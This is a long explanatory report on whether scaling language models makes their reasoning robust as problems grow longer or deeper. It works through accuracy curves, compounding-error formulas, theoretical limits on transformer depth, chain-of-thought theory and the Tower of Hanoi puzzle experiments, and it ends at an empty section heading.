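# Does scale make AI reasoning robust? What falling accuracy on longer and deeper problems shows

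## The question and how to read an accuracy curve

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and the best of them now do serious mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Yet a model that reliably solves a short problem often fails when the problem is longer, even though the longer version requires only more of the same steps.

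Suppose a model is told that A is older than B and B is older than C, and has to say whether A is older than C. Current models almost always get this right. Now suppose the chain has forty people, the statements are shuffled, and the question is about the first person and the last. The rule is the same, so a person who understands it needs only patience to find the answer. Do larger and newer models stay accurate as the chain grows, or does their accuracy still fall, only at longer lengths?

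This report calls reasoning robust if its accuracy holds when a problem gets longer or deeper but needs no new idea. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) argue that because a fixed procedure solves every problem of a given type, a model that has really learned the procedure should cope with chains deeper than those in earlier tests. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the goal is a system that applies an algorithm reliably, and that whether to call this reasoning is a side issue.

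### Scale and written reasoning

Scale means the size of a model and the amount of computation its developers use to train it. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026). Developers build bigger models partly because of the scaling laws, which show that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power law in parameters, training data and computation (*The Geometry of Thought*, 2026). Under a power law, each doubling of size cuts the loss by roughly the same percentage. The scaling hypothesis goes further and holds that larger models trained on more data get predictably better at a widening range of tasks. The scaling laws only describe how well models predict the next token, so researchers have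 to measure separately how well they follow a forty-step chain of reasoning.

Newer models also differ from older ones in more than size. Afridi and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI discloses less about how it built GPT-5 than it did about GPT-3. If GPT-5 correctly solves a chain of ages that GPT-3 got wrong, scale is only one of several possible causes. The cleanest evidence about scale comes from models of different sizes within one family, released together and trained in much the same way.

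Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text of intermediate steps that a model produces before its answer. In the ages example it might run "A is older than B, and B is older than C, so A is older than C; C is older than D, so A is older than D". In 2022 researchers found that models answered simple logic and mathematics problems better after seeing worked examples, or merely after being asked to think step by step. A reasoning model is one trained to write such steps at length without being asked. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. Writing the extra text uses computation while the model is answering, and a user can often get more of it without changing the model's parameters, so an improvement from longer written reasoning is not an improvement from scale. The text is not a dependable record of how the model reached its answer, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute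 stressed to Quanta Magazine, although she agrees that it raises accuracy. An accuracy curve counts only final answers, so a model that gets a chain of ages right after a muddled derivation scores the same as one that reasoned correctly.

### Depth, input length and problem size

Lee and Hwang, in *When Reasoning Collapses*, define reasoning depth as the number of inference steps a problem requires. Depth counts only the steps that a solver must take one after another, because each needs the previous result. In the ages example, each link followed counts as one step, so comparing A with C has depth two and comparing A with F has depth five.

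Input length is the amount of text the model receives, counted in tokens. Inserting three pages about the weather between "A is older than B" and "B is older than C" makes the input far longer but leaves the depth at two. Problem size is the number of things the problem contains, here the number of people. With forty people in the chain, asking whether A is older than B still has depth one, because one statement answers it. Asking about the first and last person raises the depth to thirty-nine, although the list is the same.

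In most tests the three quantities rise together, which makes a falling curve hard to interpret. The logic problems that Al-Negheimish and colleagues wrote in Prolog, a programming language for facts and rules, grow from a median of 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22, with a correlation of 0.97 between depth and length. A model that fails at depth 22 may have lost track of the argument or may have overlooked one line in a very long text. To separate depth from length, they also wrote problems in which the text stays fixed and only the depth of the question changes, just as one can ask about near or distant neighbours in a single list of ages. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) separates the remaining pair and reports errors by both problem size and inference depth.

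### Reading the curve

An accuracy curve plots the share of problems a model solves against depth, input length or problem size. The invented figures below give the percentage of correct answers to yes-or-no questions about ages, where "yes" is right exactly half the time.

| Links to follow | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 96 | 80 | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| Larger model | 99 | 98 | 93 | 70 | 54 |
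| A flat curve | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The start of the curve shows whether a model can do the task at all. If a model fails on problems with one link, its failure on problems with twenty reveals little about the effect of depth. Both models in the table start with near-perfect accuracy, so any later drop has to do with the added links.

The next feature of the curve is the bend, the depth at which accuracy starts to fall substantially. The smaller model's curve bends by five links, and the larger model's doesn't bend until after ten. Suppose a model had the same small chance of a slip at every link, say 2%, and never corrected itself. It would get every link right in 82% of chains of ten and 67% of chains of twenty, and its accuracy would decline from the start. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) fits curves of this kind to two of its three types of task. A curve that stays near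 the ceiling and then drops sharply does not fit a constant slip rate. Something about the later steps, or about the longer text, has made each step harder. The steepness of the fall after the bend helps to tell these cases apart but cannot identify the cause by itself, because a model that runs out of room to write before it answers can also produce a sharp drop.

Finally, reading an accuracy curve requires knowing the chance level, the score that guessing would get, which is 50% on yes-or-no questions. If the task were instead to list all forty people from oldest to youngest, guessing would almost never succeed, and the same failure would bring the curve down to about zero. A score just above chance therefore overstates how many questions a model can work out. If it works out a share *x* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is *x* + (1 − *x*)/2, so a score of 60% means it worked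 out only 20% of the questions. A model can also score 50% by answering "no" to every question, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues saw several leading models drift towards doing this on deep problems.

Their measured curves have roughly the same shape as the invented ones. All eight models started with near-perfect accuracy, and most were close to 50% beyond depth 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed highly accurate the longest, up to depth 16, but fell to 67% at depth 20. By the formula above, this means it worked out about a third of the questions at that depth.

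### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument over scale conflates claims that need different evidence. One is that larger models score higher at every depth, which researchers test by comparing the heights of two curves. Another is that larger models' curves still fall as problems get deeper. Both claims hold in the table, the first by a wide margin. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the table that scale has solved the problem, or that scale is useless.

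A much stronger claim is that the curve of a large enough model would stay flat. Only then could a user lengthen the chain of ages without first checking that the model is still accurate. This claim is hard to test because every experiment stops at some depth, and a curve that is flat up to forty links may bend at four hundred. Any model with a fixed chance of an uncorrected slip at each step must fail eventually, so the most one can reasonably ask for is a curve that stays flat over the depths people need. A bend in one model's curve shows that this model is not robust, but it cannot rule out a larger future model that is. Experiments can still show a trend in how far the bend moves as models grow and whether the fall beyond it becomes gentler.

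### Two positions

Peiyang Song, a student at the California Institute of Technology, stated the sceptical position carefully in Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind* in April 2026: "Scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures." *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), the survey behind his remark, includes studies in which models handle each component of a problem but fail to combine them, and do worse as the number of combinations grows. Such a model can state that A is older than B and that B is older than C, yet fail to conclude that A is older than C. Song does not regard neural networks as a dead end, but he expects that human-level reasoning may need new architectures, training aimed at robustness and closer integration with structured methods of reasoning.

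Other sceptics of scale make similar-sounding claims about AI's overall abilities rather than its reliability on long deductions. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argues that pure scaling has failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Either could be right even if a future model follows chains of ages perfectly, because a system can be reliable at long deductions and still fall well short of general intelligence.

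On the other side, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if they hold for another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute". His forecast is about capabilities in general, from which one can infer that accuracy on long chains of reasoning should improve too.

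In 2025, Apple researchers reported that reasoning models collapse on puzzles as the puzzles grow. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that this result came from a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have this quirk. Al-Negheimish and colleagues measured GPT-5.5's accuracy curve on a different task, so their result does not refute his claim about the puzzles. But it shows that OpenAI's repair, whatever it was, did not make the model's deductions robust in general.

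The two positions conflict less than their tone suggests. Song's sentence contains the words "alone" and "all", and the gains that Amodei expects need not come from scale alone, since developers also keep changing how they train models. If a new training method flattened the curve, both men could say they had been right. They would disagree about whether more parameters and more training computation would be enough with nothing else changed. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, whose view falls between theirs, told Quanta Magazine that newer models push their "inference horizon" further out, though unevenly, and that most of the time they probably have not learned the underlying algorithm. On that view, the bend in the curve keeps moving further out, but the curve never becomes flat. Such a weakness could persist without slowing AI down much. Toner says in *Taking Jaggedness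 Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, that uneven abilities in general may well last and that AI may still be very disruptive in the short run.

### Why forecasters care

Short tasks are easier to test than long ones, so forecasters would like to use results on short tasks to predict performance on long ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arithmetic. Step accuracy, *p*, is the probability of doing one step correctly. If *p* stays constant and the model never corrects a mistake, it completes *t* steps without error with probability *p* to the power *t*. The horizon length is the number of steps the model can complete at a chosen success rate *s*, usually 50%, which is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For a model that follows a single link between two people correctly 99% of the time, the horizon is 69 links. At 99.9% it is 693. A gain of less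 than one percentage point on single links therefore makes the horizon ten times as long.

Short tests can thus make progress look slower than it is. They can also overstate a model's reliability on long tasks, because the calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on the hundredth step as on the first. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy declines as a task goes on, partly because of what they call self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when the preceding text contains its own earlier errors. A forecast for fifty-step chains based on 99% accuracy on single steps would therefore be too high. Larger models handled longer tasks in their experiments, but self-conditioning persisted until models were trained to reason in writing.

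The alternative is to measure long tasks directly. The research group METR does this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises METR's finding that this length has been doubling every few months. Forecasters who extend such a trend assume that progress on today's tasks will carry over to tasks nobody has measured, and assumptions of this kind can be wrong. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, a senior employee of an AI company told 80,000 Hours that he now expected AGI later than before, because gains in reasoning on problems with easily checked answers had not spread to problems with hard-to-check answers.

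## Theory: compounding errors and limits on step-by-step computation

Theory gives two reasons to expect accuracy to fall as a chain of ages grows. A model that follows forty links has forty chances to make a mistake, and one uncorrected mistake can make the answer wrong. A model can also do only a limited number of dependent operations before it has to write a token, so a long chain may exceed what it can work out without writing out its steps. Writing out the steps eases this limit, but each one is another chance to make a mistake.

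### From step accuracy to horizon length

The horizon formula introduced earlier rests on the assumption that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, so that *n* steps all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting *p* to the power *H*, the horizon length, equal to the chosen success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and therefore

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

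| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The choice of success rate matters a great deal. A model that follows 69 links with even odds manages only 22 if it has to be right four times in five, and a user who wants 99% reliability can trust it with a single link. When *p* is close to 1, the horizon at 50% is roughly 0.69 divided by the slip rate, 1 − *p*, so halving the slip rate doubles the horizon. (The philosopher Toby Ord has applied the same constant-rate assumption to tasks measured in human working time.)

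Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known use of this arithmetic against language models. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, he defined *e* as the probability that any given token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with *n*, and he concluded on his slide, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that with an error rate of 1% per token, half of all answers would have gone wrong after about 70 tokens, and with 0.1%, after about 700, roughly a page of text.

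LeCun's *n* counts tokens, whereas the horizon formula above counts steps, and one step of reasoning may take many tokens. If each link in a chain of ages took twenty tokens, a step accuracy of 99% would correspond to an error rate of 0.05% per token. His conclusion therefore depends on how small *e* is and on whether it is the same for every token.

LeCun has acknowledged part of this. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from the same month as the Harvard lecture, he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". His slides for a seminar at New York University (LeCun, 2025) include the words "assuming independence of errors" next to the formula. He still held that only a major redesign could help, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) reported that he still considered the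 approach essentially a dead end, though for broader reasons than this formula, including that language models learn from text and neglect other kinds of data.

Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same equation. A model needs a step accuracy of 93.3% for a 50% horizon of 10 steps, 99.3% for 100 steps, and 99.93% for 1,000. The horizon can therefore double at regular intervals, as METR has observed for software tasks, even as the gains in step accuracy get smaller.

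A pessimist can accept all of this and still object that halving the error rate is hard and only doubles the horizon. The formula can't settle that dispute because it doesn't include how hard an improvement is to achieve. If the error rate fell as a power law in training computation, as the loss does, the horizon would also grow as a power law, and each doubling of the horizon would require multiplying computation by the same factor. That would fit Kambhampati's observation that newer models keep extending their inference horizon.

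### When errors are neither constant nor final

According to Miranda, (1 − *e*)ⁿ assumes that the error probability is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

Independence matters less than LeCun's caveat suggests. Even when steps depend on one another, the probability of a run without mistakes is the product of the step accuracies, as long as each step's accuracy is measured only among runs with no earlier mistakes. This probability falls exponentially when that conditional accuracy stays the same from step to step. If the error rate instead started at 1% and shrank by a twentieth at every step, the probability would level off at about 82%.

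Dependence between errors does make the formula inaccurate when *p* is an average across problems. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of the problems and makes errors on 2% of the steps in the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, so by the formula it should complete 37% of problems with a hundred steps. It actually completes 57%, most of them from the easy half. An accuracy curve that stays above *p*ⁿ may therefore reflect only a mixture of easy and hard problems.

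Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the idea that every token carries the same risk. They distinguish key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the remainder, which grammar and the preceding text largely determine. From earlier studies they estimate that 5% to 10% of tokens are key. If an answer of *n* tokens contains *k* key ones, they put its probability of being correct at about

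(1 − *e*_key)ᵏ × (1 − *e*_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where *e*_key is the error rate on key tokens and *e*_non is the much lower rate on the others. Suppose key tokens go wrong 1% of the time and the others never do. An answer of 1,000 tokens with 90 key ones is then correct 40% of the time. With a uniform error rate of 1%, it would be correct 0.004% of the time.

That is a large difference, but if key tokens always made up 9% of the text, accuracy would still decay exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly. It avoids exponential decay only if the number of key tokens, *k*, grows more slowly than the length of the text, *n*, and Arbuzov and colleagues consider several ways this might happen. If *k* grows with the logarithm of *n*, accuracy falls as a power law. If *k* grows with the square root of *n*, an answer of 10,000 tokens contains 100 key ones and is correct 37% of the time. If *k* stops growing,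 the risk of error stops growing too. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that the predicted curves are "arguments from supporting evidence rather than fitted curves".

Their hypothesis is plausible for an essay, which may depend on only a few decisions however long it is. But in a chain of ages, following forty links takes forty decisions, so the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the problem's depth, and the formula reduces to *p*ⁿ again, where *n* is the number of links.

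Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that letting a model answer several times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 17.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They argue that if errors compounded uniformly, several attempts would produce several failures. But suppose a model solves a long problem in 30% of its attempts and its wrong answers scatter over many different numbers. The correct answer will usually win the vote, even if every single attempt obeys *p*ⁿ exactly. (On a yes-or-no question all the wrong answers coincide, and voting loses this advantage.)

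*Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) gives more direct evidence that a few tokens matter most. The study sampled many continuations from points within a wrong solution and looked for critical tokens, after which every sampled continuation ended in a wrong answer. Replacing these tokens raised accuracy considerably. The critical token was often not the one that human annotators had marked as the mistake, and the paper suggests that it may signal trouble before an error becomes visible. These results support the view that risk is uneven across tokens. They also partly support LeCun's argument, because some tokens do, in practice, take a model out of the set of correct answers for good.

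Other mistakes can be corrected. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that a model reasoning in writing can arrive at a wrong estimate and then correct it. The probability of error then rises and falls again, which the formula does not allow. If only the final answer counts, however, a text that contains a mistake and its correction still counts as correct. One can then keep the formula by redefining *e* as the probability of a mistake that the model never corrects, which may be far lower than the rate at which it makes mistakes.

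Miranda suggests modelling recovery with two states, on track and off track, and a fixed probability of moving from each to the other at every step. The table shows the percentage of runs on track at the end for this model, one with a constant slip rate, and one with a rising slip rate. All three start with a slip rate of 1%.

| Number of steps | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant slip rate, no recovery | 90 | 82 | 61 | 37 |
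| Slip rate rises by 0.1 points per step, no recovery | 86 | 67 | 17 | 0.2 |
| Constant slip rate, 10% chance of recovery per step | 94 | 92 | 91 | 91 |

In the middle row, the slip rate at the fiftieth step is only about 6%, but the horizon at 50% success shrinks from 69 steps to 29. The accumulated risk grows with the square of the number of steps, so the curve starts close to *p*ⁿ and then falls below it. Extrapolating from the model's accuracy on ten steps would therefore badly overestimate its accuracy at fifty.

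If a model can recover from its mistakes, the curve flattens instead. When it slips with probability *e* and recovers with probability *r* at each step, the share of runs on track settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*), here 91%. Such a model would still make mistakes, but it would be robust in the sense that matters here, because its accuracy would stop falling as problems got longer.

Real models show both tendencies. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy can decline over a long task even when all of the model's earlier answers are correct, which pulls the curve below *p*ⁿ. Self-conditioning sets in only after a mistake, so it cannot reduce the share of flawless runs, but it makes recovery less likely.

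Recovery also requires noticing the error. Miranda is thinking mainly of systems with a hard checker, such as Lean, which checks mathematical proofs line by line and rejects invalid steps. He proposes fitting both the two-state model and (1 − *e*)ⁿ to measured curves, but has not yet reported doing so. For a model that works alone and cannot tell wrong steps from right ones, *r* is close to zero and the original formula applies. LeCun's formula is therefore correct for some systems and wrong for others, depending on the recovery rate. Model size has no known theoretical effect on that rate.

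### Why one pass through the model is shallow

LeCun also wrote on a slide in the Harvard lecture that language models have "a constant number of computational steps between input and output". He explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a model uses the same amount of computation for each token whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, whereas people think for longer about harder questions.

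The constant comes from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. It first turns each token of the input into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates all the lists at the same time, using only the output of the layer below. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. Within a pass, a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a longer input gives each layer more to do but doesn't add layers.

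In the ages example, a model that followed one link per layer would run out of layers after a few dozen people. It can do better by working on all parts of the chain at once. In the first round, it combines "A is older than B" with "B is older than C" to link A to C, and at the same time links C to E, E to G, and so on. The next round combines the first two of these links to get from A to E. The distance covered doubles each round, so six rounds are enough for the 39 links between the first and last of forty people. The number of rounds grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the chain's length, but the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough chain will still need more rounds than the model can perform.

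Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized this intuition in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC0 if it answers immediately. TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the size of the input and the longest path through the gates has a fixed length. Each gate in a threshold circuit checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on. The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical, so the limit is not caused by rounding.

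Many reasoning problems probably lie outside TC0. One is directed graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a route of one-way streets leads from one place to another. The shuffled chain of ages is a particularly simple case of it. Others are solving systems of linear equations and drawing conclusions from if–then rules. Nobody has proved that these problems lie outside TC0, but complexity theorists believe it about as firmly as they believe that P differs from NP. If they were wrong, the theorem would not exclude any of these problems.

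Even if the conjectures hold, the theorem has limits, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. It applies only to inputs above some unspecified length, so a transformer may solve all the shorter cases. It concerns only exact solutions, so a transformer could still be right on most inputs. It also does not cover models that read their own output before answering, as every reasoning model does.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace this limitation to the feature that made scaling possible: transformers process all the tokens of a passage in parallel. This lets developers train them on enormous amounts of text. They suggest, explicitly as speculation, that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff. If they are right, scaling cannot remove the limitation, because scaling depends on the parallelism that causes it.

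*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the limit on a problem that resembles a shell game with five cups. The model reads a list of moves, each of which rearranges the cups, and has to give the final arrangement. The moves come from a set called A5 and allow sixty arrangements, so guessing succeeds 1.7% of the time. If the standard conjectures hold, a model with a fixed number of layers cannot do noticeably better than guessing once the list is long enough. The researchers trained small transformers to answer without writing any steps. The training data included the correct arrangement after every move, so a lack of feedback could not explain a failure. A model with two layers kept track of about 8 moves, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. The two- and four-layer models kept track of about the same number of moves however long the list was.

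### More parameters and more layers

A large model usually has more layers than a small one, but the number of layers does not rise in proportion to the number of parameters. Most of a transformer's parameters are in tables whose sides are proportional to the model's width, the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. The parameter count therefore grows roughly with the number of layers multiplied by the square of the width. A developer can quadruple the parameters by doubling the width, without adding layers.

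For the cup problem, adding depth (more layers) helps far more than adding width. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) trained two series of transformers on the problem, one of increasing width and one of increasing depth, and recorded the longest list of moves each model handled with at least 95% accuracy. Each doubling of the width added about seven moves, while every 4.8 additional layers doubled the number of moves. By the fitted curves, a model with six layers and a width of 512 handles about 23 moves. Doubling its width raises this to 30. Increasing it to 24 layers instead, which requires about the same number of parameters, raises it to about 310.

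The curve's constants differ between experiments. By the same curve, eight layers should handle about 31 moves, but He and colleagues reached about 110 with a different training set-up. In both experiments, the number of moves a model can handle increases steeply with the number of layers.

The theorems in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* explain the pattern. If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can solve the cup problem, and every other problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, at any length. It can also solve directed graph connectivity, by the doubling method described for the chain of ages. If the number of layers stays fixed, a wider model can still solve only problems in TC0 unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length, which is infeasible.

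*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* reaches a more favourable result for width, showing that a fixed number of layers suffices for a range of graph problems if the width grows in proportion to the input. The two results can both hold, since they need not concern the same problems or allow each layer the same operations. But a width that grows with the input means a new, wider model for every larger graph, and users cannot widen a trained model to fit a longer problem.

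The theorems on layers also show how much a fixed number of layers can do. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers, the number in the small open model OLMo 7B, are enough to track states over 107 tokens and to solve connectivity for graphs with 128 points. With the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the number of tokens rises to about 440,000. The larger model has ten times the parameters but only two and a half times the layers, yet in principle it can track states over inputs thousands of times as long. The TC0 theorem therefore does not prove that large models must fail on chains of forty people, which fit comfortably within the bound for 32 layers.

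The figures for graphs are less impressive because the construction requires many blank padding tokens, which give the model room to store intermediate results. The number of tokens is the cube of the number of points, so a graph of forty people needs 64,000 and a graph of 128 points needs about two million.

Training also does not always find the parameters a transformer needs to solve a problem, even when such parameters exist. A study by He and colleagues included a variant of the cup problem that a fixed number of layers can solve at any length, but their transformers did not learn the solution. Without written steps, they scored 25% on lists of 128 moves, which is what a model gets by working out the part of the answer that requires only counting and guessing the rest. Sinha and colleagues found that much larger models, even at around a trillion parameters, could not add up more than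 about six numbers from a list without written reasoning. Addition can in theory be done in parallel, so a fixed number of layers could solve both problems, and the limit on layers cannot explain these failures.

So the theorems don't prove that scale must fail, but they give little reason to expect it to succeed. They do identify a resource that parameter count doesn't measure, which is the number of operations a model can perform in sequence. The transformers in Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs increase this number by running the same block of layers repeatedly, more times for longer inputs. This adds computation while the model is answering, but no parameters.

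### Written reasoning as extra steps

Ordinary language models can already repeat their layers, because they run through them once for each token they produce. After a model writes "A is older than C", that sentence becomes part of its input, and the next forward pass can build on it. LeCun conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the computation available for an answer is proportional to the number of tokens in it.

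*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much power a transformer gains from writing out steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, about ten steps for a thousand tokens, the gain is small. In their later paper on layers, Merrill and Sabharwal show that such a model remains within TC0. A layer is therefore more useful than a written step in one respect, since a logarithmic number of layers is enough to solve the cup problem but, if the usual conjectures hold, a logarithmic number of written steps is not.

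If the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input length, the model can solve the cup problem by writing down the arrangement after each move. More generally, it can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading its input once. These problems are called regular languages. The model can solve directed graph connectivity if the number of steps grows with the square of the input length. With any polynomial number of steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches similar conclusions under different assumptions about precision.

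The proof for P shows why the written steps help. Merrill and Sabharwal design a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and writes one token for each step of the machine. The transformer retrieves what the machine last stored at a given place in memory from the relevant token in its own text. Because the text serves as the memory, the layers only have to carry out one simple step at a time, and a fixed number of layers is enough.

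This refutes the claim that the design of language models rules out long serial computation, but it doesn't show that any existing model performs such computation reliably. The construction uses hand-chosen ideal parameters and a slightly idealised transformer, and it assumes that the model writes every token correctly. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial number of forward passes through a large model is likely to be intractable in practice.

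On problems that need serial work, the written steps have to carry the result forward; more text alone is not enough. He and colleagues prove that replacing a transformer's written reasoning with anything that does not depend on the content of that reasoning, such as filler, reduces accuracy to the best that a fixed number of layers could achieve. This holds however the transformer was trained. Their small transformers solved the cup problem perfectly on lists of up to 128 moves when they wrote down every arrangement. When filler replaced the written steps, the same models scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is chance level.

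He and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning of four open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without their reasoning, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems in one pass, and the largest solved the most. But accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points at every size, so the share of problems that depended on written reasoning did not shrink in larger models. The theory doesn't predict that this share would stay so stable, and the result is only weak evidence about scale because the largest model was also trained differently.

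In one of their experiments on the cup problem, some models were trained to write down the arrangement only after every second move or at longer intervals, and all of them stayed at chance level. The theory does not predict this failure. A text with half as many steps still grows in proportion to the list of moves, and four layers can easily combine two moves in one pass. The theorem therefore does not rule out such a shortcut, but training failed to find it.

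### Both limits at once

Once a model writes out its steps, the number of layers limits it less, and compounding errors become the main theoretical threat. Slip rates on the cup problem vary widely between models. A score of 100% on 128 moves, rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, implies a slip rate of at most about four in a million per move, if the model never corrects itself. Other small transformers, which He and colleagues trained further with rewards only for correct final answers, scored between 71% and 80% on lists of 32 moves, which by the same calculation implies slips on roughly 1% of moves. The transformer's design therefore does not force a high slip rate, and the right training on a narrow task can bring the rate close to zero.

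General-purpose models do much worse on the same task. He et al. described the task to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, as a series of rotations of an object with sixty possible orientations. With its full written reasoning, the model named the correct final orientation in 62% of cases after four rotations, 29% after eight, and at most 7.5% after any longer series. When filler replaced this reasoning, it scored at most 3% at every length, so its accuracy depended on the written steps.

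A constant slip rate that gives 62% accuracy after four rotations would give 38% after eight and 24% after twelve. Measured accuracy is lower, clearly so at twelve, as would be expected if the slip rate rose with the number of rotations. But the prompt also lists what each rotation does to all sixty orientations, so each additional rotation lengthens the input as well as adding a step. Here too, either depth or input length could be causing the extra errors.

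## Puzzles that grow: the Tower of Hanoi experiments and their critics

Most tests of depth have the same weakness as the rotation task, because the prompt gets longer as the number of steps grows. The Tower of Hanoi is an exception. Describing a puzzle with ten disks takes hardly more words than describing one with five, but solving it takes about thirty times as many moves. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. They reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Critics responded within weeks. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and in a November 2025 revision Shojaee and colleagues accepted some of the objections and rejected others.

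### Four puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to get the whole stack to the third peg. To free the largest of *n* disks, the solver must first move the other *n* − 1 to the spare peg. The largest disk then moves once, and the other *n* − 1 move again, to sit on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the smallest number of moves for *n* disks, then

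*M*(*n*) = 2 × *M*(*n* − 1) + 1.

The minimum number of moves for *n* disks is *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1, so one disk needs 1 move, three need 7, eight need 255, and ten need 1,023. The same short method works for every size, so adding disks makes the solution longer without requiring a new idea.

In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap between them, and the solver must swap the two groups by sliding or jumping checkers forwards. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacked blocks, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

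Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics tests. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better on the 2025 one. This suggests that the models' training data included some of the 2024 problems. Researchers can generate a puzzle at any size and use a simulator to check every move.

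### Where accuracy collapsed

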